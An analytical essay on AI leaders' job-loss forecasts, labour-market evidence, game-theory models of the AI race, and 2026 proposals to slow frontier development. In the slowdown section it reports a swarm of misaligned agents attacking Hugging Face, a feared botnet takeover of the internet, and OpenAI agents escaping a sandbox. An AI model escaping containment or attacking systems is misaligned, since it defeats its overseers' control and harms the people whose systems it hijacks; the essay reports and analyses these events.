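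Altman's retreat was narrower than the headlines suggested. He was talking about jobs lost so far, and he said the danger "still may" materialise. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* noted that in the same appearance he conceded that some kinds of work, including customer support, would largely disappear.

Two weeks later, Suleyman defended his forecast on The Verge's podcast Decoder, in the episode *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*. When the host read the forecast back to him, he objected, "I said tasks," and added that the distinction was perhaps "too nuanced even for the Financial Times". That was unfair, because the newspaper's own post about the interview, reproduced by TechSpot, also said "tasks". Suleyman had indeed said "tasks", but he had also named four professions and given a deadline of 18 months at most,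 so listeners understandably thought about jobs. He also told the host that over the longer term AI would automate more and more "work, tasks, jobs, roles".

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, makes the same distinction with an example. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people were warning students a decade ago not to become radiologists, and that there is now a shortage of them. He said that reading scans is one of a radiologist's tasks, while the job is to care for patients. Geoffrey Hinton gave the most famous of those warnings in 2016, saying that medical schools should stop training radiologists. Huang's example is a fair reply to Hinton, but a doctor still has to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and we can infer little about paralegals from one failed prediction about a licensed profession. Gizmodo counts Huang among the executives who have changed their message. His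 view on overall job losses may not have changed much, since Fortune (2025) had already described it as the opposite of Amodei's in July 2025.

In May 2026, Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that this 10% expands to fill people's time, so they get about ten times as much done. He was drawing on the Jevons paradox, named after an English economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal because they made it cheaper to use. In June he was pessimistic again, suggesting that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*.

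### What a forecast about tasks leaves open

A job is made up of several tasks. When AI takes over some of them, the effect on employment depends largely on how much more of the service customers buy once it becomes cheaper.

Suppose AI takes over 60% of the work of drafting contracts. A lawyer now does only 40% of the work on each one, so she can finish 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as many in the same hours. Suppose also that the price falls in proportion, to 40% of what it was. Economists describe the response of customers with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, customers will buy 2.5^*e* times as many contracts. Dividing this by the output of each lawyer gives employment as a multiple of its old level:

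2.5^*e* ÷ 2.5 = 2.5^(*e* − 1)

The second column of the table gives the results. The other two change one assumption each.

| Elasticity of demand | AI does 60% of the work, price falls in proportion | AI does 60%, but pay is only half of the price | AI does 90%, price falls in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −37% | −52% | −68% |
| 1 | No change | −43% | No change |
| 1.5 | +58% | −32% | +216% |

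The headline "AI will automate 60% of legal tasks" would be equally true in all three rows of the second column. Readers couldn't tell from it whether employers would cut more than a third of the jobs or need over 50% more workers.

The hopeful results depend on generous assumptions. The basic formula assumes that lawyers' pay is the whole cost of a contract, AI is free, and competition makes firms pass on every saving. In the third column, pay is only half of the price, and the rest (rent, software fees, profit) stays the same. The price then falls only to 70% of its old level, and even at an elasticity of 1.5, about a third of the jobs are lost. Keeping employment steady would require an elasticity of about 2.6.

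The formula also assumes that wages stay the same, that the existing staff can do the remaining work, and that customers keep responding the same way however low the price falls. Above all, it ignores time. A firm can dismiss people this quarter, but new customers may take years to arrive. Lichtenberg notes that this is a particular problem for Amodei because he has repeatedly said that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind.

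Amodei's remark about the last 10% depends on a condition. If each worker produces ten times as much, everyone keeps a job only if customers buy ten times as much. At a demand elasticity of 0.5, two-thirds of the jobs would disappear. If AI can do the last 10% as well, even unlimited demand wouldn't preserve jobs, because companies could meet it without hiring anyone. Much of the disagreement about jobs is about whether AI will stop short of that point and, if so, for how long.

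An average for a whole profession can also hide what happens to beginners. The examples of vulnerable work in the original Axios interview included the document review that first-year lawyers learn from. A firm that uses AI for all its document review might double its business, hire more senior lawyers and take on no trainees. So the distinction between tasks and jobs is least reassuring for beginners, the people Amodei's forecast was about.

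### The employment record so far

By mid-2026 there was no sign of a general collapse in employment. US unemployment was 4.2% in June. In a July essay, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, compared workers by how many of their tasks people use Claude to automate. He found that unemployment had not worsened among workers with more of these tasks relative to the rest. He also pointed out that there was no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue for which Claude handled every task.

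McCrory works for a company with an interest in reassuring the public, but his finding contradicts its chief executive, and other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Fortune reported that Yale Budget Lab researchers, using government survey data up to March 2026, found no significant change since the release of ChatGPT in the mix of occupations or in how long people in jobs exposed to AI stayed unemployed. Stanford researchers cited in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) found that unemployment had risen since 2023 mainly in the sectors least exposed to AI.

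Young workers have fared worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of Americans. It found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, so struggling companies alone don't explain the decline. But it can't fully rule out that employers who hired too many juniors in the 2021 boom were cutting back on juniors in particular.

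McCrory accepts that hiring of young people in exposed occupations has slowed. This is consistent with his unemployment figures, partly because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last occupation, so a graduate who never gets a first job as a paralegal isn't counted as an unemployed paralegal. If employers reduce their workforce by not hiring, as Axios expected them to do at first, unemployment figures by occupation are a poor measure of the reduction.

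Younger workers have done worse so far, but Altman expected older workers to suffer more. In August 2025 he said he was less worried about the 22-year-old than about the 62-year-old who doesn't want to retrain (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history*).

Software is a useful test of the argument about demand. Suleyman said in June that AI had caught up with people in coding over the previous six months. If automating tasks led directly to job losses, demand for programmers should have fallen. But in May, openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed were up by more than 18% on the year, while all openings were down by 4.3%. Some of these openings may go unfilled, and many may be for experienced people, but the figures are consistent with companies wanting much more software as it gets cheaper.

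Layoff announcements are less reliable evidence. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 for which employers gave AI as a reason. Altman said in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing", meaning that companies blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, though he thought some of the displacement was real (Rogelberg, 2026). Companies may also cut staff to pay for AI that does not yet do those people's work. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, made this point to Axios after Meta dismissed nearly 8,000 employees in a year when it planned to spend at least $125 billion on AI. Altman later told CNBC that the companies he knew that had adopted AI most were "also the ones hiring the most" (Outlook Business, *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*). Even if that is true, AI may not have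 created any of the jobs, because growing companies tend to both buy new tools and hire people.

Even the more pessimistic estimates are far below Amodei's range. According to a headline in Fortune (2026), Goldman Sachs estimated that the US was losing 16,000 jobs a month to AI, or 192,000 a year. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so roughly 10 million more would have to be out of work for unemployment to rise from 4.2% to 10%. At Goldman's rate that would take about 50 years, even if none of them found another job. For unemployment to reach 10% by 2030, the rate of job loss would have to be about 13 times as high.

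The argument about demand is harder to make for call centres. Altman expects customer support largely to disappear. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts only slower growth for customer support representatives through 2034, according to Lichtenberg. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, is more hopeful than either. Rogelberg reported in May that Slok had noted steady or rising employment in call centres despite the spread of AI, and expected cheaper calls to let companies serve more customers. This would add jobs only if the elasticity of demand were above one, and few people want to call customer service more often because calls cost companies less to answer.

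### Forecasts that have not come due

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Dario Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | The earliest date has passed without it | Axios |
| February 2026 | Mustafa Suleyman | AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks | February to August 2027 | Not yet due | The Decoder |
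| February 2026 | Sam Altman | AI's effect on jobs will begin to be "palpable" | "The next few years" | No fixed date | Fortune |
| July 2026 | Peter McCrory | AI will not make unemployment noticeably higher | July 2027 | Not yet due | Lichtenberg |

Amodei's forecast allowed up to five years, so a calm labour market in 2026 is evidence against the early part of his range but hardly any against the rest. Axios also expected the change to come gradually and then suddenly. Anyone who predicts a quiet period before the losses can cite a quiet labour market as confirmation, which makes the forecast very hard to fault before 2030.

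Suleyman's deadline is much nearer, but people may still disagree about the result in August 2027. "Fully automated" could mean that AI is able to do most of these tasks or that employers have handed them over, which might happen many years later. Some forecasts can never be proved wrong because they give no date. Altman once said that AI would handle 40% of work tasks "in the not very distant future". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take* recalled the remark when he softened his message.

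### Evidence or share price

Altman says he softened his tone because the job losses he feared had not happened. The evidence supports him, at least for the labour market as a whole, but it explains less well why he spoke up when he did. Fortune (2026) reported that as recently as March he had said that if people find it hard to "outwork a GPU", the chip that runs AI, the balance of power between labour and capital changes, and that nobody knew what to do about it. Employment did not change dramatically between then and his appearance in Sydney.

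Rogelberg and others noticed that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters had reported the week before that OpenAI would file confidentially within weeks, and the company was said to be aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion. But a company about to sell shares might not want to play down job losses. Investors hope to profit partly from employers paying for AI instead of for people, and sceptics used to explain the alarming forecasts as a sales pitch to investors. If a desire for money explains the alarm and the reassurance equally well, it doesn't explain why the companies moved from one to the other.

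Anthropic also doesn't fit this theory, because it was heading for the stock market too but kept warning about job loss. In the week of Altman's appearance, its co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale", and Amodei repeated his own warning the following month.

Political pressure fits the timing better. By spring 2026, more than half of Americans feared that AI would put someone in their household out of work, local campaigns were blocking data centres, and somebody had attacked Altman's house. An AI company needs data centres whether or not it goes public, though going public makes any delay more costly.

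Altman's change of position was also smaller than it looked. Noahpinion calls it "more evolution than revolution", and his record supports this. According to Fortune (2023), he was already saying in June 2023 that AI would do longer and longer tasks while people worked out how the pieces fitted together. *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen* (Schneid, 2026) quotes him as saying both that whole categories of job would be "totally, totally gone" and that the people affected would "find all sorts of new things to do". He had long expected both the losses and the new work. In 2026 he lowered his estimate of how fast the losses would come and began to stress the new work, though the evidence supports the lower estimate better than the new emphasis.

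The host of Decoder told Suleyman that it looked to his listeners as if the whole industry had promised to replace every job, run into political resistance and then softened its stance. Suleyman answered that his views had not changed in the past six months, and pointed to a book of warnings he had written three years earlier.

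## The race argument for building a technology its makers call dangerous

Executives who expect AI to eliminate many jobs, or who think it could kill everyone, are still building it. Their usual defence is the race argument, the claim that a developer should build dangerous AI because rivals will build it anyway and would do so less safely or for worse ends. Altman's caricature shortened this to getting there before "those bad guys". In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

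1. Powerful AI is coming, whatever any one company decides.
2. Some of the people who would build it are more careless than others, or have worse aims.
3. A company at the frontier can influence how safe AI becomes, through its research, its example and its say in the rules.
4. A careful developer should therefore build powerful AI.

A careful developer that joins the race adds a competitor, which gives the others a reason to hurry. The race argument therefore also depends on the developer's influence doing more good than this extra pressure does harm.

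### The argument in the developers' own words

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field, and he wanted the technology to belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied that evening that it was "probably worth a conversation", and they launched OpenAI that December. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces them.

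Altman did not explain why Google would be worse. A reason appears in a September 2017 email from Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's other founders, sent less than two years after the company was founded. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis, whose company belonged to Google, might create one. But they were writing mainly to warn Musk, their co-founder, that the structure he wanted for OpenAI could give him "unilateral absolute control".

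Several founders of Anthropic had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives more technical reasons for working at the frontier. It argues that the most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It adds that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers would probably need them to prove it.

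Anthropic acknowledged that its safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, which it said it must try hard to avoid, and that rapid progress might set off "competitive races" between companies or nations. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but used it for research, and released Claude to the public only when the gap with other public systems had narrowed. By the company's own account, its argument for building depends on safety being achievable. It described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and said its role would then be to sound the alarm and help stop anyone from building it. Anthropic said it should always act as though this scenario might be true unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

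*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out how its models should behave, calls the company's decision to build AI "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. That same month, Amodei treated its arrival as certain, calling humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable".

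The claim that powerful AI is inevitable is easier to defend for one company than for all of them together. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could prevent it by closing, but that doesn't mean they couldn't delay it together. Altman's 2015 plan assumed that one organisation could hire a large part of the field's best talent. If so few people mattered that much, their choices could at least affect when powerful AI arrived. Racing to build a technology may bring it ten years sooner, even if it was certain to arrive eventually.

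By 2025 China had replaced Google as the rival to beat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian states such as China. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later he wrote, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". US officials had adopted similar language. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's later AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title.

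The argument about China depends on the often unstated assumption that a superintelligence would do what its owner wants. If Christiano is right that people will lose control of such a system unless alignment improves, one built before then would serve neither American democracy nor the Chinese Communist Party, whichever country owned it. Fear of dictatorship is therefore a reason to win the race only once somebody has solved alignment. Until then, the race argument depends on the separate claim that Chinese developers would be less careful.

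### A race between two companies

An invented game shows how two companies can end up racing even though both would be better off if neither did. Each chooses either to be careful or to rush. For each company, winning is worth 100, losing to the rival is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 10% if one rushes and 20% if both do. If there is no catastrophe, companies that made the same choice each win half the time, but a company that rushed alone beats its careful rival 90% of the time.

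If both are careful, each expects 0.98 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 58.8. The same calculation gives the other results in the fourth column below. The last column differs only in counting a catastrophe as a loss of 400 instead of zero.

| This company | Its rival | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff, catastrophe worth 0 | Expected payoff, catastrophe worth −400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 2% | 58.8 | 50.8 |
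| Rushes | Careful | 10% | 82.8 | 42.8 |
| Careful | Rushes | 10% | 25.2 | −14.8 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 20% | 48 | −32 |

A company that values a catastrophe at zero does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. It gets 82.8 instead of 58.8 against a careful rival, and 48 instead of 25.2 against one that rushes. So both companies rush and get 48 each, although both could have had 58.8 by being careful. Their rushing also raises the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 20%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and executives describe the same situation when they say they can't slow down alone.

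The dilemma disappears if a catastrophe is bad enough. Against a careful rival, rushing gains 24 points but adds 8 percentage points of risk, so it stops paying once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 24 ÷ 0.08 = 300. Against a rival that rushes, the corresponding figure is 228. Above 300, being careful is better whatever the rival does, and neither company needs an agreement or even needs to trust the other. (Between 228 and 300, each company does best by doing the opposite of its rival.)

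This is awkward for people who say both that AI could cause human extinction and that competition leaves no choice but to race. If catastrophe is a loss of 300, it is 320 points below a rival's win, which is 80 points below winning. Anyone who still wants to rush against a careful rival must therefore think the drop from losing to catastrophe is at most four times the drop from winning to losing. Few people would accept that ratio if catastrophe meant the death of everyone they know.

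A company might, in effect, treat a catastrophe as no worse than bankruptcy, because it can't lose more than everything it owns, however its employees feel about dying. That is an argument for outside rules, and it gives no reason to think the race is good for anybody else.

There are better ways to reconcile the two statements. A speaker might think that rushing adds much less risk than it does in this game, but that is hard to combine with a warning that commercial pressure makes AI dangerous. He might also think that a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, perhaps because it would bring a permanent dictatorship. Sutskever's fear of an AGI dictatorship and fears about China both tend toward this view.

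He could also believe that the risk depends on who wins. Suppose a careless rival would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it won, and a careful company only 5%. If the careful company takes its time, it has a 10% chance of winning, and the overall risk is 27.5%. If it hurries, its own risk doubles to 10%, but its chance of winning rises to 50%, and the overall risk falls to 20%. Even someone who cared only about preventing extinction would hurry in this case.

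This version of the race argument is coherent, but it relies on two further beliefs: that the rival won't react, and that the speaker's company is the careful one. If the rival responds by taking fewer precautions and its own risk rises to 45%, the overall risk is back at 27.5% and hurrying has not reduced it. Each competitor can also believe that it is the careful one, and then all of them race, each thinking it is right to do so. Listeners can't verify such a claim from a speech, which is one reason outside inspection became so important in the proposals of 2026.

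### More rivals, more enmity, more knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more general race, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

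A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain and the cost balance, at *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

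*s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*)

or total safety if the result is 1 or more. The table shows the chance of disaster from this formula and from those that Armstrong and his colleagues derived for better-informed teams. It sets *μ* at 1, so that a team can gain as much by abandoning all its precautions as by having the greatest possible advantage in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
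|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages are not forecasts, but the reasons they differ are useful. More teams make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning and so bears less of the risk it creates. Enmity between teams also adds to the danger because it makes losing worse for each team.

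A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them, so it is less careful when its lead is smaller or the enmity is greater.

At low enmity, however, two teams are safer if they know each other's capability than if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

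On this scale, the two companies in the invented game have an enmity of 0.8. Counting catastrophe as a loss of 300 lowers their enmity to 0.2, because enmity compares the harm of losing with the harm of catastrophe. Fearing extinction more has the same effect on a team's behavior as hating a rival less, so a speaker who vividly warns of extinction and then describes the rival as intolerable encourages his audience both to be more cautious and to take more risks.

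The model leaves out the race argument's claim about influence. Its teams can't publish safety methods for rivals to adopt, and customers don't reward them for being careful. Amodei's answer to such races is a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. He gives recruitment as an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

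He says the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall. He is judging his own strategy, though, and his claim is hard to check because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics object to describing AI development as a race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) summarises a 2018 argument by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that danger comes from the story of an AI race as well as from any real race. People who believe they are in a race come to see precautions as obstacles and talk less to researchers on the other side. In Armstrong's model, talk of a race could raise the risk without any change in the technology. If it made a rival's success seem twice as bad, raising enmity from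 0.5 to 1, the risk for two uninformed teams would go from zero to 50%.

By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was calling the race a "most dangerous fiction", in an argument that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, he argues, but the strong version of the story, in which the US and China compete for global dominance, comes almost entirely from the West and fits poorly with how China describes its own AI development. Many of the story's promoters benefit from it through investments or looser rules. The actual race to AGI is mostly between US-based companies.

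There is good evidence that people use the race argument to resist rules. According to *Against racing to AGI*, OpenAI has argued that particular regulations, including some on copyright, would hurt America's chances against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz's promise to beat China by outracing it in innovation instead of burdening developers with European-style regulation. Cruz made that promise more than a year before he called the risks of AI frightening.

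The race argument may be true even if it serves the developers who make it. *The three main doctrines* cites a Bank of China announcement of a trillion yuan in investment, and a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. China had said years earlier that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. These facts show that Beijing considers AI strategically important, but they don't show that it is racing to build superintelligence, since a country that only wanted a strong AI industry might do the same.

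The evidence is clearer that the United States was racing, whether or not China was. *The three main doctrines* quotes journalists who found that, whatever Biden's officials said in public, their private briefings always "came back to China". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race takes hold.

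The critics therefore have a stronger case about the effects talk of a race can have than about whether the race is imaginary. Even if they are right about the race's origins, a company that stops talking about it still has competitors. But if the contest is mainly between a handful of American companies, as the critics argue, the US government could slow them all down at once, and the companies might be able to agree on a slower pace among themselves.

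### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Amodei proposed roughly this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

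He did not want training to stop. He thought the pause that campaigners had requested in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models a "gold mine" for such research, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three parts:

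- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI progresses.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, with due attention to whether anyone could verify it.

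In the two-company game, the agreement between companies would raise each company's payoff from 48 to 58.8, and the evaluators would catch anyone who rushed in secret. The plan therefore accepts the race argument's description of the problem but not its conclusion that a company can only speed up.

An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly may be illegal in the United States, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei wrote that the government needn't take part in the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

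Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably that day. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but soon added, "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and are seeking three times their losses and a court order against the alleged agreement. They have no leaked documents, and allege that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they went ahead anyway.

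The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. But in the game, a company that slows down alone gets 25.2, the worst result available when catastrophe counts as zero. In a July statement, employees of several AI companies also complained of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs cite that statement as an early sign of coordination. If the plaintiffs win, the companies could still ask Congress for rules that bind everyone, which the plaintiffs say they don't oppose.

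Later that month, OpenAI said it was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had again escaped from a sandbox, according to a Fortune headline. A company can evidently stop for a while after an incident despite competitive pressure, but this is much easier than staying slower than its competitors for a year.

### What has followed

Amodei's request drew several objections. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that competition makes the risks worse but did not want the industry to police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that was winning. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree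 on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration called the bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by leading firms to keep challengers out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Part of the dispute is about how much the companies are asking for. In his essay, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, whereas Law360 describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models is unlikely to harm customers, but an agreement to delay better products directly limits competition, even if it also prevents a disaster.

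The companies may not need special permission for the less contentious work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether existing law already allows such cooperation or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. Guidance would help with shared testing and incident reports, but it might not protect an agreement on the pace of development, the part of Amodei's plan that addresses the race most directly.

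President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on 29 September he brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start".

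Basu summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Evaluators may make it easier to catch a careless company, but they don't remove the advantage of being first. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

In November Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the general pace of development. Such a law would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a government's limit rather than agreeing on one among themselves. He said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily.

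Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. His plan therefore lets American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, much as the strongest team does in Armstrong's model. He wants to protect that lead with export controls, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In the model, a longer lead and lower enmity both make the leader more careful. A hotline might reduce enmity, but export controls could increase it, which would offset some of the safety gained from the longer lead.

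## Why developers warn about their own product

Others besides the chair of the Federal Trade Commission have doubted the companies' sincerity. Few industries tell customers that their product might kill them, and people have offered at least five explanations for why AI developers do. Developers may believe what they say. They may be advertising the product's power, or trying to attract investors and recruits. They may want regulations that favour them, or they may want to be able to say later that they warned everybody. These explanations have different implications for who would issue warnings, when, and what they would lose by doing so, which means the record can provide evidence for or against each one.

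### Warnings that came before the products

We would expect developers with sincere fears to have voiced them before they had anything to sell, and to say the same in private. Altman published his post on machine intelligence in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed and more than seven years before ChatGPT. Amodei had read a draft. The evidence about private conversations is thinner. In about 2023 an employee of a leading AI company, and so not a neutral witness, told a journalist of having discussed the matter with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", and said it was usually "quite a genuine concern".

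The early date of the warnings doesn't prove they were sincere, because the fear was useful almost at once. By May 2015 Altman was proposing to Musk that they recruit the field's best researchers and build AI before Google did. But that appeal could only work on people who already took the danger seriously, so someone involved must have believed in it.

The companies earning the most from AI rarely warn of extinction, which suggests that such warnings are not mainly a sales technique. In late 2024 nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only current head of a big technology company to have said explicitly that AI threatens humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid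 or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has perhaps gained more from AI than any other, compared the technology to a microwave oven. In 2014 Zuckerberg reportedly tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

Some executives at the largest companies did raise these risks publicly. Sundar Pichai of Google said on television in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of AI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer signed that year's statement on extinction. Microsoft and Amazon also had large, profitable businesses that a public scare could damage, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic at first had little to offer investors except a vision of the future. The largest companies' general silence is therefore good evidence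 against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence that the warnings did nothing for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies best known for them.

### Whether doom sells

The communication scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". The most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. A customer who believes the warning will also believe the machine can do routine work such as answering email. Serazio thinks the warning promotes the product whether or not the speaker intends it to.

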